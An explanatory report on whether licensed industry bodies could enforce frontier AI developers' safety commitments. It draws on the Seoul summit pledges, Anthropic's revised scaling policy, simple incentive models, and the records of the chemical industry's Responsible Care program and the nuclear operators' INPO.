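# Licensed industry bodies for enforcing frontier AI safety commitments

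## What a licensed industry body is and what problem it addresses

A licensed industry body is a private organization, funded by the firms in an industry, that regulates those firms with the state's permission. It writes rules of conduct, inspects the firms and punishes those that break the rules. The state's license gives the body either authority over other companies or the power to decide which firms get a legal advantage. A body that writes and enforces rules for its own members is a self-regulatory organization (SRO). A government agency that can approve, change or overrule what the body does is its supervisor. For example, American stockbrokers may not trade unless they belong to FINRA, an SRO with a federal supervisor.

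Several people now want something similar for frontier AI developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable. These companies have made public promises about how they will test, secure, release or withhold their models. Nobody outside the companies can make them keep those promises, and competition gives each company a reason to weaken its own.

### What the developers promised, and who can enforce it

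The broadest set of promises dates from May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, had agreed to common safety commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the eight commitments. Each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them, to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below a threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It also promised to publish a framework explaining all this before the next summit, in France.

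Each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether it has crossed them, which weakens a promise that looks strong on its face. Under the accountability section, companies are to have internal governance, assigned roles and sufficient resources. They are also to give the public some transparency, except on sensitive commercial information. The commitments are expressly voluntary, with no provision for an inspector or penalties. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who wrote a safety report for the summit, welcomed them at the time but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported.

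By November 2025 the number of signatories had grown to twenty, but eight of them had still not published the promised framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of the published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The scores were low, which the researchers say may be natural in such a young field. More important for enforcement, they found that the wording is often too vague for an outsider to determine whether a company has kept its commitment.

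Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model, and published a six-page version three weeks later. In August, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of violating the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini*). Google answered that it was honoring them. Part of the dispute was over whether a public "preview" counts as "deployment", a term the letter asked Google to define. No one had the authority to impose a definition on Google or to rule on the accusation.

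Anthropic withdrew a safety pledge altogether. In September 2023 it became the first developer to publish a framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which amounted to a pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if they did not. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contains that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives "a collective action problem" as the reason. The total risk depends on what every developer does, so if one pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors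 are blazing ahead".

How much Anthropic gave up is debatable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones. They had already thought a real pause unlikely, and they note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They also report a second justification for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold triggered very burdensome measures, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but the old text had read as an obligation to do so.

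In the same document, Anthropic says that the best way to implement safety recommendations across the industry is likely to be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

### When a commitment holds

Let *g* be what a developer gains by breaking a commitment, *p* the chance that someone catches it and *S* the penalty that follows. A developer that looks only at the money keeps the commitment when

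*p* × *S* ≥ *g*.

Deterring violations can require very large penalties. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer would earn an extra $200 million by skipping a pre-deployment evaluation (a test for dangerous capabilities before release) and reaching the market sooner. If the chance of being caught is 0.4, the penalty must be at least $500 million for the expected penalty to match that gain (0.4 × $500 million = $200 million). If vague wording in the commitment cuts the chance to 0.1, the penalty must be at least $2 billion. If a statute caps fines at $100 million, skipping the evaluation is profitable even when detection is certain.

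Under the Seoul commitments, *S* is bad publicity and perhaps a letter from legislators. Bad publicity matters to a developer because its staff and customers read the news, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic's old pledge did increase the reputational damage a reckless release would cause. But *S* is still unlikely to amount to hundreds of millions of dollars. An order suspending a model could cost a developer far more than any fine a legislature would write into law, but no penalty can take more than the company has. Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, which argues for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, that developers will discount their liability for a catastrophe that would bankrupt them anyway. The penalty therefore has to apply when a developer skips a test, before anything has gone wrong.

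A developer can also leave instead of keeping or breaking its commitment, so a second condition is needed. Let *L* be what the developer loses by leaving. Compared with keeping the commitment, breaking it yields *g* − *pS* on average and leaving yields *g* − *L*. The commitment holds only if both *pS* and *L* are at least as large as *g*. In February 2026, Anthropic was able to leave its pledge without breaking it by amending its own document, and it lost some trust as a result.

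Competition makes *g* large. The table below gives the profits of two developers, A and B, in millions of dollars, depending on whether each keeps or weakens a safety commitment. The figures are again invented.

| | B keeps its commitment | B weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its commitment** | A 300, B 300 | A 0, B 500 |
| **A weakens it** | A 500, B 0 | A 100, B 100 |

If B keeps its commitment, A earns 300 by keeping its own and 500 by weakening it. If B weakens, A earns 0 by keeping and 100 by weakening. A therefore earns more by weakening whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both weaken and earn 100 each when they could have earned 300 each. They earn less when both weaken because neither takes customers from the other, while both run a higher risk of an accident that brings lawsuits and bans on the whole industry. The penalty from the earlier example costs a developer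 that weakens its commitment 200 on average. With that penalty, if B keeps its commitment, A earns 300 either way. If B weakens, A earns 0 by keeping and loses 100 by weakening. A slightly larger penalty makes keeping the commitment strictly better in both cases.

Two firms that compete year after year might keep their promises without the threat of a penalty, each for as long as the other does. Anthropic's new policy makes roughly this kind of promise. It will delay a highly capable model if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. (It also promises to delay when it has a clear lead.) But conditional cooperation requires each firm to see what the others are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition applies. Rivals that agreed to delay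 releases could run into antitrust law, which forbids agreements among competitors that restrain trade.

The table is also based on the assumption, which may be false, that the developers themselves are better off when all of them are careful. If the lower right-hand cell were 400 each, they would not be. No developer would then want a strict industry body, and a body left entirely to its members would write weak rules. The table also leaves out the harm that an accident does to everyone else, so the state may have reason to be dissatisfied even with rules that the companies have agreed among themselves and are content with.

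### What the state can do

The state has six broad options, which the next table lists in order of increasing involvement.

| What the state does | Who writes the rules | Who punishes | What leaving costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerates a private body | The members | The body, by censure or expulsion | Some reputation |
| Recognizes a body and rewards membership | The body, within criteria the state sets | The body; the state can withdraw recognition | The reward |
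| Licenses several competing bodies | Each body, or a state commission for all of them | Each body, by refusing approval; the state can revoke a body's license | Little, if another body accepts the firm |
| Makes membership of one body compulsory, under a supervisor | The body, with the supervisor's approval | The body, with appeal to the supervisor and the courts | The right to do business |
| Creates a public-law body in which industry shares control | A board of industry and public members | The body, with public powers | The right to do business |
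| Regulates directly | The legislature and an agency | The agency and the courts | The right to do business |

AI developers already have a purely private industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates work on risk management among its members. Every major American lab except xAI belonged to it when Thomas wrote in April 2026. The Forum has no statutory authority, and a member that finds a rule too expensive can resign.

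A reward for membership is enough to keep a developer from resigning only if it is worth more than what the developer would gain by leaving. Protection from certain lawsuits, for example, might be worth $50 million a year to a developer. That would keep it in the body while the rules cost little to follow, but would not outweigh the $200 million gain in the example above. The state can increase the reward, but if the reward is immunity from lawsuits, the public loses claims it would otherwise have had.

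When there are several licensed bodies, firms choose which one's rules to follow, much as American companies choose which stock exchange to list on. In one proposal that Thomas discusses, firms that join a certified body get a liability shield, but all of them lose it if one member's lapse leads the state to decertify the body. This gives members a reason to watch each other and to avoid lax bodies. California's SB 813, a related bill that was still pending when Thomas wrote, would have a state commission license private verifiers of AI safety.

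Compulsory membership changes the calculation more than any earlier step, because it makes *L* the value of the whole business. A developer can still break a rule and hope to go unnoticed, but it can no longer escape the rule by resigning. In the United States, this option also raises a constitutional issue, because the private non-delegation doctrine bars a private body from exercising government power unless an agency controls it. The supervisor is therefore legally required there, as well as being a safeguard.

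A public-law body differs from a supervised SRO mainly in that the legislature creates it, so the industry cannot dissolve it or rewrite its constitution. The companies hold seats on the board, but their influence is limited to their votes.

Governments usually regulate dangerous technologies directly. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) describes the British agencies that oversee medicines, aviation and nuclear power this way. On November 10, 2026, Australia's government announced a similar plan for AI, with a new regulator of frontier AI companies that could impose "significant penalties", though Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft law, start date or threshold yet for which companies it would cover. A state that regulates directly can also license the developers themselves, which is different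 from licensing a body to regulate them. Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes licensing developers in a framework that Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes.

Thomas gives two main reasons for involving the industry. First, what a regulator needs to know about training methods and test results is either proprietary or unwritten knowledge held by lab staff, who are hard to recruit under government pay and hiring rules. Second, an SRO can change a testing benchmark immediately and give its supervisor a period in which to reverse the change, while legislation takes years. These are good reasons to involve lab researchers, but weaker reasons to give their employers votes. An agency with its own fee income and the freedom to set salaries would solve part of the problem, and Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating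 AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency instead.

### One body or several

If the state licenses an industry body, it has to decide whether to license only one. The argument for a monopoly is that a developer that can choose among bodies will compare their expected penalties for a violation. Suppose breaking a rule is worth $200 million to a developer, and three bodies have expected penalties of $250 million, $220 million and $90 million. Only the first two meet the enforcement condition, because their penalties exceed the gain from a violation. A developer that wants to remain free to break the rule will therefore join the third, and a body funded by members' fees has a strong incentive to attract such developers with low penalties. The state can police the bodies to prevent this, but it then needs to know whether their tests are good.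 Thomas argues that it would end up running its own tests and duplicating the bodies' work.

A single body also sets a single standard, so results from different developers are comparable, terms like "deployment" have one definition, and no company loses customers by obeying a rule that its rivals can avoid. If a statute authorizes the body, companies can coordinate on safety without exposing themselves to antitrust suits, which Thomas counts among the main advantages of the financial model.

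However, a monopoly body also risks capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it regulates rather than the public. Any regulator can be captured, but one for frontier AI would be unusually exposed. Thomas expects it to have perhaps a dozen members, each with outsized political influence, and his design would give each a seat on the board. If they weakened a rule, they would weaken it for the whole industry, and there would be no stricter body for comparison. His safeguards are independent directors, whistleblower protection and a supervisor willing to step in. He adds that the companies already influence policy by lobbying in private, so a formal process with public comment would be an improvement. That may be true, but a company with a vote has fewer people to persuade than one that can only lobby. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace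 a Broader Regulatory Framework*, draws a more cautious lesson from finance, that SROs can fill a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

The other objection is that incumbents will use the body to shut out rivals. Thomas thinks this danger is small in AI, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power and compliance adds little to that. That argument addresses the cost of compliance, but not rules that some competitors cannot satisfy at any price, such as a requirement that developers be able to withdraw a model after release. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can comply easily, but one that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) cannot recall them once others have downloaded them. That company could ignore the rule if the body were voluntary, but a compulsory body would force it to stop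 publishing weights. There might be good safety reasons for such a rule, but the company's competitors would have helped write it.

In December 2026 it was still undecided whether AI would have one such body, several or none. The Trump administration was considering a regulator modeled on FINRA in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. The same month President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Democrats take control of Congress in 2027 and will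 have a chance to legislate, though they are likely to find it difficult, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

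## Responsible Care, a chemical industry program without state backing

Responsible Care is a set of safety and environmental rules that the American chemical industry's trade association imposed on its members in 1989. No law required it and no agency supervised it. Chemical plants must report their toxic emissions and serious accidents to the federal government, so economists have been able to test whether members did better on these measures than other companies.

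The program was a response to the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies also lost market value, according to *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003). *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little on its own to improve its reputation. The association also expected stricter laws and hoped to forestall them.

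By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of the program, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. Other industries also copied the idea. After the BP oil spill of 2010, a national commission recommended that offshore drillers set up something similar.

### What members promised and what happened if they didn't deliver

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output by volume. It made adopting Responsible Care a condition of membership, but chemical companies did not have to join, and most small producers did not.

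Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes covering pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, product handling by suppliers and customers, and emergency planning with neighboring communities. The codes contained over 100 management practices, which specified procedures but not results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

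Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never expelled one. It relied instead on offers of help and on meetings where executives of leading firms pressured those that lagged. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other. A company that disliked a penalty could also resign.

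In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that Responsible Care required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. In 1996 the industry association introduced voluntary peer reviews, which checked whether a company had suitable management systems, not how much it emitted or whether it was breaking the law. When the campaign group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

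### Who joined

A voluntary program that cannot turn away bad companies is open to adverse selection, because the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to join. Membership improves their reputation and can help them in court, where they can argue that an accident was not due to negligence because they followed the industry's accepted practice. A member that feels less outside pressure after joining may even reduce its efforts, a problem known as moral hazard.

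King and Lenox found that Responsible Care members in 1990 tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals. Such companies had the most to lose from a bad industry reputation, so joining made sense for them even if others took advantage of their efforts. But members tended to operate in dirtier sectors, and they emitted more than other companies of similar size in the same sectors.

That the 1990 members were dirtier than nonmembers is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it looks, because most of them belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed and so cannot have joined for the program's reputation. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, and they were also dirtier than those that stayed out, though the difference was smaller. King and Lenox add that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier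 than they were.

If adverse selection is the problem, a credible threat of expulsion should reduce it. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compares four trade association programs, including Responsible Care. It found that dirtier companies were not drawn to the forest and paper industry's program, which backed its rules with expulsion, as they were to Responsible Care. The result fits the theory, though four programs are too few to rule out other differences between the industries.

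### Toxic emissions

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using the federal Toxic Release Inventory. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members at any given time after 1990. For each year, they scored a plant by the difference between its emissions, weighted by toxicity, and their estimate of what a plant of its size and sector would normally emit. A firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size. They tested whether members' scores improved faster than those of non-members.

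Members improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation of annual changes was about 0.4. The estimate controls for size, sector and initial emissions, but not for unmeasured differences between firms. In a second model, which controlled for all such differences that stay constant over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That model's estimate depends entirely on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the program did harm, but they are more confident that it did not help.

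The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members cut theirs markedly faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox raise the possibility that the program drew public attention to the companies outside it, which would make non-members an imperfect comparison group.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for selection using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect pollution at the plant in question. For example, local pressure to clean up a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey would make membership more attractive to Dow. Membership would also cover Dow's plant in Louisiana, but the pressure in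 New Jersey would not itself change that plant's emissions. If pollution in Louisiana changed anyway, the program would be the likely cause.

With this method, they estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants of non-members. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by 4% a year on average, so the increase equals nearly four years of reductions. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. An earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which used a smaller sample and measured air pollution per employee, found no significant average effect, with plausible values from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Before correcting for selection, the draft found that members' pollution per employee was about 20% higher than non-members'. The correction brought this down to between 3% and 5%, because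 much of the gap arose from firms that found it hard to cut pollution being more likely to be members.

None of these estimates shows a benefit from membership.

### Accidents

The results for accidents point the other way. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms, again from 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one worker or hospitalized three, and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 of these per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%.

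That is a very large effect, and it depends heavily on the correction for selection. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that accidents were more common at members' plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 for non-members. The model arrives at a 69% reduction because it estimates that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the program, almost four times the rate of non-members. Members may have run much more dangerous plants, but the estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

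The instrument was the share of a firm's emissions that were hazardous air pollutants, which federal law required it to cut anyway. A firm with a large share could therefore join at little extra cost. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the equipment used to capture these pollutants plays no role in preventing falls or explosions. But if firms under this legal pressure also modernized their plants in ways that made them safer, the method would wrongly count the improvement as an effect of Responsible Care.

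They also tried a simpler method, matching members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar recorded characteristics. This gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the main estimate. Matching cannot correct for unrecorded hazards, so it understates the benefit if members' plants had more of them. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size. The effect may also have been temporary. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect of membership on accidents between 1995 and 2010, and suggest that either the program made a difference only in its early years or non-members had caught up.

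Selection makes members look worse than they should in both sets of studies. Correcting for it reduces the apparent harm in the pollution studies and turns an apparent harm into a benefit in the accident studies. The remaining difference is probably financial. Preventing accidents lowers a company's insurance and liability costs, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that much of the prevention comes from managers' attention, which costs little. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and some of the reported chemicals were not regulated at all, so a company gained little by emitting less of them. In terms of the condition *p* × *S* ≥ *g*, the gain from breaking a safety promise was small or negative, so members could be expected to keep it with almost no penalty. The gain from breaking the pollution promise was larger, and the association had no penalty to offset it.

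### Outside auditors

In 2002 the association announced an overhaul that required every member to hire an accredited auditing firm to inspect its headquarters and plants. The first round was due between 2005 and 2007, with a renewal every three years. One reason for the change was that the law had come to cover much of what the codes did. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13% of the program's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Criticism may have been another reason. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had a direct role in helping the program achieve its promise.

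Later studies found little evidence that the auditors affected emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in their published version of the same study, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in emissions at members' plants after certification became mandatory with the change at non-members' plants, and found no discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same kind of comparison for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

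The independent auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing progress toward them, so a plant could pass without meeting any particular limit on emissions. Better inspection raises the chance of catching a violation only if the rules are specific enough to violate, and most of these were not. An audit of an AI developer's safety framework would have the same weakness if it checked only that the developer had followed its own procedures.

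### When a regulator is watching

Companies may be more likely to keep voluntary promises when a public agency is already inspecting them. Short and Toffel (2010) tested this in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, using data on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had promised the Environmental Protection Agency to police their own compliance were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, but less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were also less likely to follow through, which is a problem for any program that attracts poor performers.

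King and Lenox likewise conclude that a self-regulatory program may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in its success. Peer pressure worked among American nuclear operators, but a federal regulator backed it. King and Lenox also warn that outsiders will often struggle to get the information they need. Their own study was possible only because the law required chemical companies to publish emissions data, and they thought a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many other industries.

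### A shared reputation

Frontier AI developers are in a similar position to the chemical companies after Bhopal, because a catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably turn the public and legislators against all of them. Companies that share a reputation have good reason to found an industry body, but much less reason to obey it.

Suppose an accident at any one of twelve developers would cost each of them $1 billion in lost business and new restrictions. A safety measure costs a developer $50 million a year and lowers that developer's chance of causing an accident by one percentage point. If all twelve adopt the measure, each pays $50 million and avoids about $120 million in expected losses, so all of them should be willing to join a body that requires it. But a developer that secretly skips the measure saves $50 million and adds only $10 million to its own expected losses, while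 adding $110 million in total to its competitors' losses. Unless the body can detect this and impose an expected penalty of at least $40 million, each developer does best by joining and not complying.

The numbers are invented, and a developer that expects to bear most of the damage from its own accident would have more reason to be careful. A small membership of about a dozen would also help, since each member would bear a larger share of the harm it causes than one chemical company among hundreds. But King and Lenox noticed another drawback of a shared reputation in the chemical industry. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch suffer directly if the fish disappear, whereas the chemical companies shared only the public's opinion of them, which their association could protect either by making plants cleaner or by persuading people that the plants were already clean.

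## The nuclear operators' institute, backed by regulator and insurer

American nuclear utilities faced the problem of a shared reputation ten years before Responsible Care began, and they built a much stricter body to protect it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), founded in 1979, inspects and rates the country's commercial nuclear plants. The utilities fund it through dues, and their chief executives sit on its board. No statute requires membership, but every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor has always been a member.

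Unlike the chemical association, INPO can turn to others when a member ignores it. It has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them, and of an insurer that the utilities own together.

### Why every utility joined

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. One company ran the plant, but the reaction from the public and regulators hurt the whole industry's profits and slowed its growth. A presidential commission's investigation of the accident helped persuade the utilities to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year.

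Joseph Rees called the utilities *Hostages of Each Other* in the title of his book about INPO. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which draws on Rees, their shared reputation gave them a reason to police one another but sometimes also led them to suppress damaging information. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to reveal evidence that hurt both companies, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

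A shared financial stake had not been enough to make the operators create such a body. Since 1975, federal law had required every operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant, but they would owe the money only after one happened. They set up no effective system for checking on each other until after Three Mile Island.

After the accident, the utilities also founded Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that covers damage to their plants. A utility must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy. The ratings agency AM Best says that NEIL "essentially underwrites" all property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). A utility that left INPO would have to find another insurer for plants worth billions of dollars, so *L*, the loss from leaving, is large even though no law imposes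 it. The insurance requirement better explains why utilities stay than why they first joined, when the accident was recent and they feared much harsher regulation.

NEIL also gives its members a direct interest in each other's safety. It can charge each member a retrospective premium of ten times its annual premium, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*. A utility that pays $3 million a year, for example, might owe another $30 million because of another member's accident.

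### How an evaluation works

INPO describes its methods in a chapter it wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Each plant sends INPO operating data every month and also reports equipment failures and mistakes. An INPO employee who follows about six plants reviews this material for signs of decline.

An INPO team visits each plant roughly every two years. Full peer reviews by 18 to 25 experts alternate with smaller visits, whose size depends on how well the plant has been doing. Many team members work at other utilities. INPO has about 305 permanent staff and expected the industry to lend it another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

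INPO's team watches operators handle simulated emergencies, observes work around the plant and considers whether managers enforce their own standards. Unlike Responsible Care's auditors, the team looks at how people do the work, and it compares this with standards that often go beyond federal requirements.

The team then rates the plant from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and presents its findings to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. It often adds subjective impressions at the meeting to warn the utility of problems that have not yet affected the plant's performance. The utility also receives a written report, and INPO later checks that the utility has fixed the problems.

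The report is confidential. Members may not pass it to outsiders or use it to gain a competitive advantage, and INPO expects them to keep it out of lawsuits. INPO argues that plant staff would not speak frankly otherwise. But NEIL gets a copy, and the results affect what the utility pays for insurance.

INPO keeps the details of a plant's evaluation private even from other members, though utilities can compare their operating data with the rest of the industry's. If a utility does not improve, INPO's head raises the matter with its chief executive and then, if necessary, with its directors. The utility may also have to appear before INPO's board, which consists mostly of the heads of other utilities. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to the involvement of top executives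 and harsh but private peer review, rather than fines or public embarrassment.

### What the regulator adds

INPO cannot close a plant, but the NRC can, which gives a utility a reason to take INPO's criticism seriously. When INPO notices something a utility must report to the NRC, it tells the utility's managers and leaves them to report it. If they fail to report a violation of federal rules, INPO makes sure the NRC learns of it.

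The NRC relies on INPO in turn. Federal rules require utilities to train their staff to a certain standard, and the NRC accepts accreditation by a board within INPO's training academy as evidence that they do. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, an interview with Gallier (2026), Place, an INPO executive, says accreditation is the only part of INPO's work directly tied to federal regulation. Five board members decide each case, and three must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The NRC reviews the process every year.

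### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, resisted INPO for three years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the dispute in a confidential letter to the company's directors in January 1988. A senior executive of the company forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

After an evaluation in December 1984, INPO told the chief executive that the plant's performance was declining. A year later it gave the plant a rating of 5, and Pate wrote that standards there were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were defensive at the exit meeting. Pate wrote again and then met the two top executives privately. Senior NRC officials also complained to the company. In October 1986 INPO found some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

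The plant was in much worse shape than that rating suggested. Late in 1986, the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers told management about the operators' conduct, and when that didn't help, they told the NRC. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the company to shut down both reactors because the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run them safely, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988).

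Witnesses in the company's own investigation alleged that almost every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months. One witness said that everyone in the control room had been asleep on one occasion. Witnesses also described video games and rubber band fights. INPO had visited the plant five months before the shutdown and found it improving. Operators know when a visiting team is watching them, which may be why engineers who shared their shifts learned more than INPO did.

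Management did not change its attitude immediately after the shutdown. In September 1987 INPO rated the plant 5 again, and the NRC's chairman rebuked the company's executives. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that a spokesman called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard the chairman give. At an exit meeting in October, the chief executive in effect asked INPO why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized. In December the company at first refused to let INPO read its internal investigation.

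Pate bypassed the executives and told the directors in his letter that corporate headquarters was at fault, and that the company had punished plant staff while apparently holding nobody at headquarters responsible. He also asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the leadership of the NRC. (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes what seems to be the same episode as a leak to the NRC, but Pate made the request openly.) Austin sent the NRC its copy on January 29, commenting that the letter raised no new substantive issues. He resigned as president on February 3, according to the advocacy group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). By September the company had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette, whom the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) names in a letter to the NRC.

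The letter probably hastened these departures. But the plant had already been shut down for nine months when Pate wrote it, and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart the reactors. Before the shutdown, more than two years of private warnings and the lowest possible rating had achieved little, even though NEIL had arranged in 1984 to receive INPO's reports. INPO's power over a resistant member therefore seems to have depended mostly on the regulator.

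### The performance record

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time. In the three years before August 2010, they produced more than 90% of what they could have produced at full power, Claims Journal reports. According to INPO's chapter in the NRC report, the median capability factor, the share of maximum output that a plant can deliver, was above 93% at the end of 2024, and workers' collective radiation exposure was close to its lowest level ever. Emergency reactor shutdowns, known as scrams, reached record lows two years in a row but became more frequent in late 2023 and early 2024.

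By 2030, INPO also wants to halve the number of "consequential events", which it regards as precursors to more serious ones. It called this goal challenging in a text dated January 2025. A year later, Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its annual target every year. Both assessments come from INPO, and an outsider without access to its data would struggle to judge between them.

The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island. This is weaker evidence of good oversight than it appears, because such accidents are rare even without it. If one happened every 30 years on average, there would still be a 22% chance of getting through 45 years without any (*e*^−1.5 ≈ 0.22).

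It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and over the following decades equipment improved and operators gained experience. When states began to deregulate electricity in the 1990s, many utilities sold their reactors to companies that specialized in operating them and had more to gain from keeping them running.

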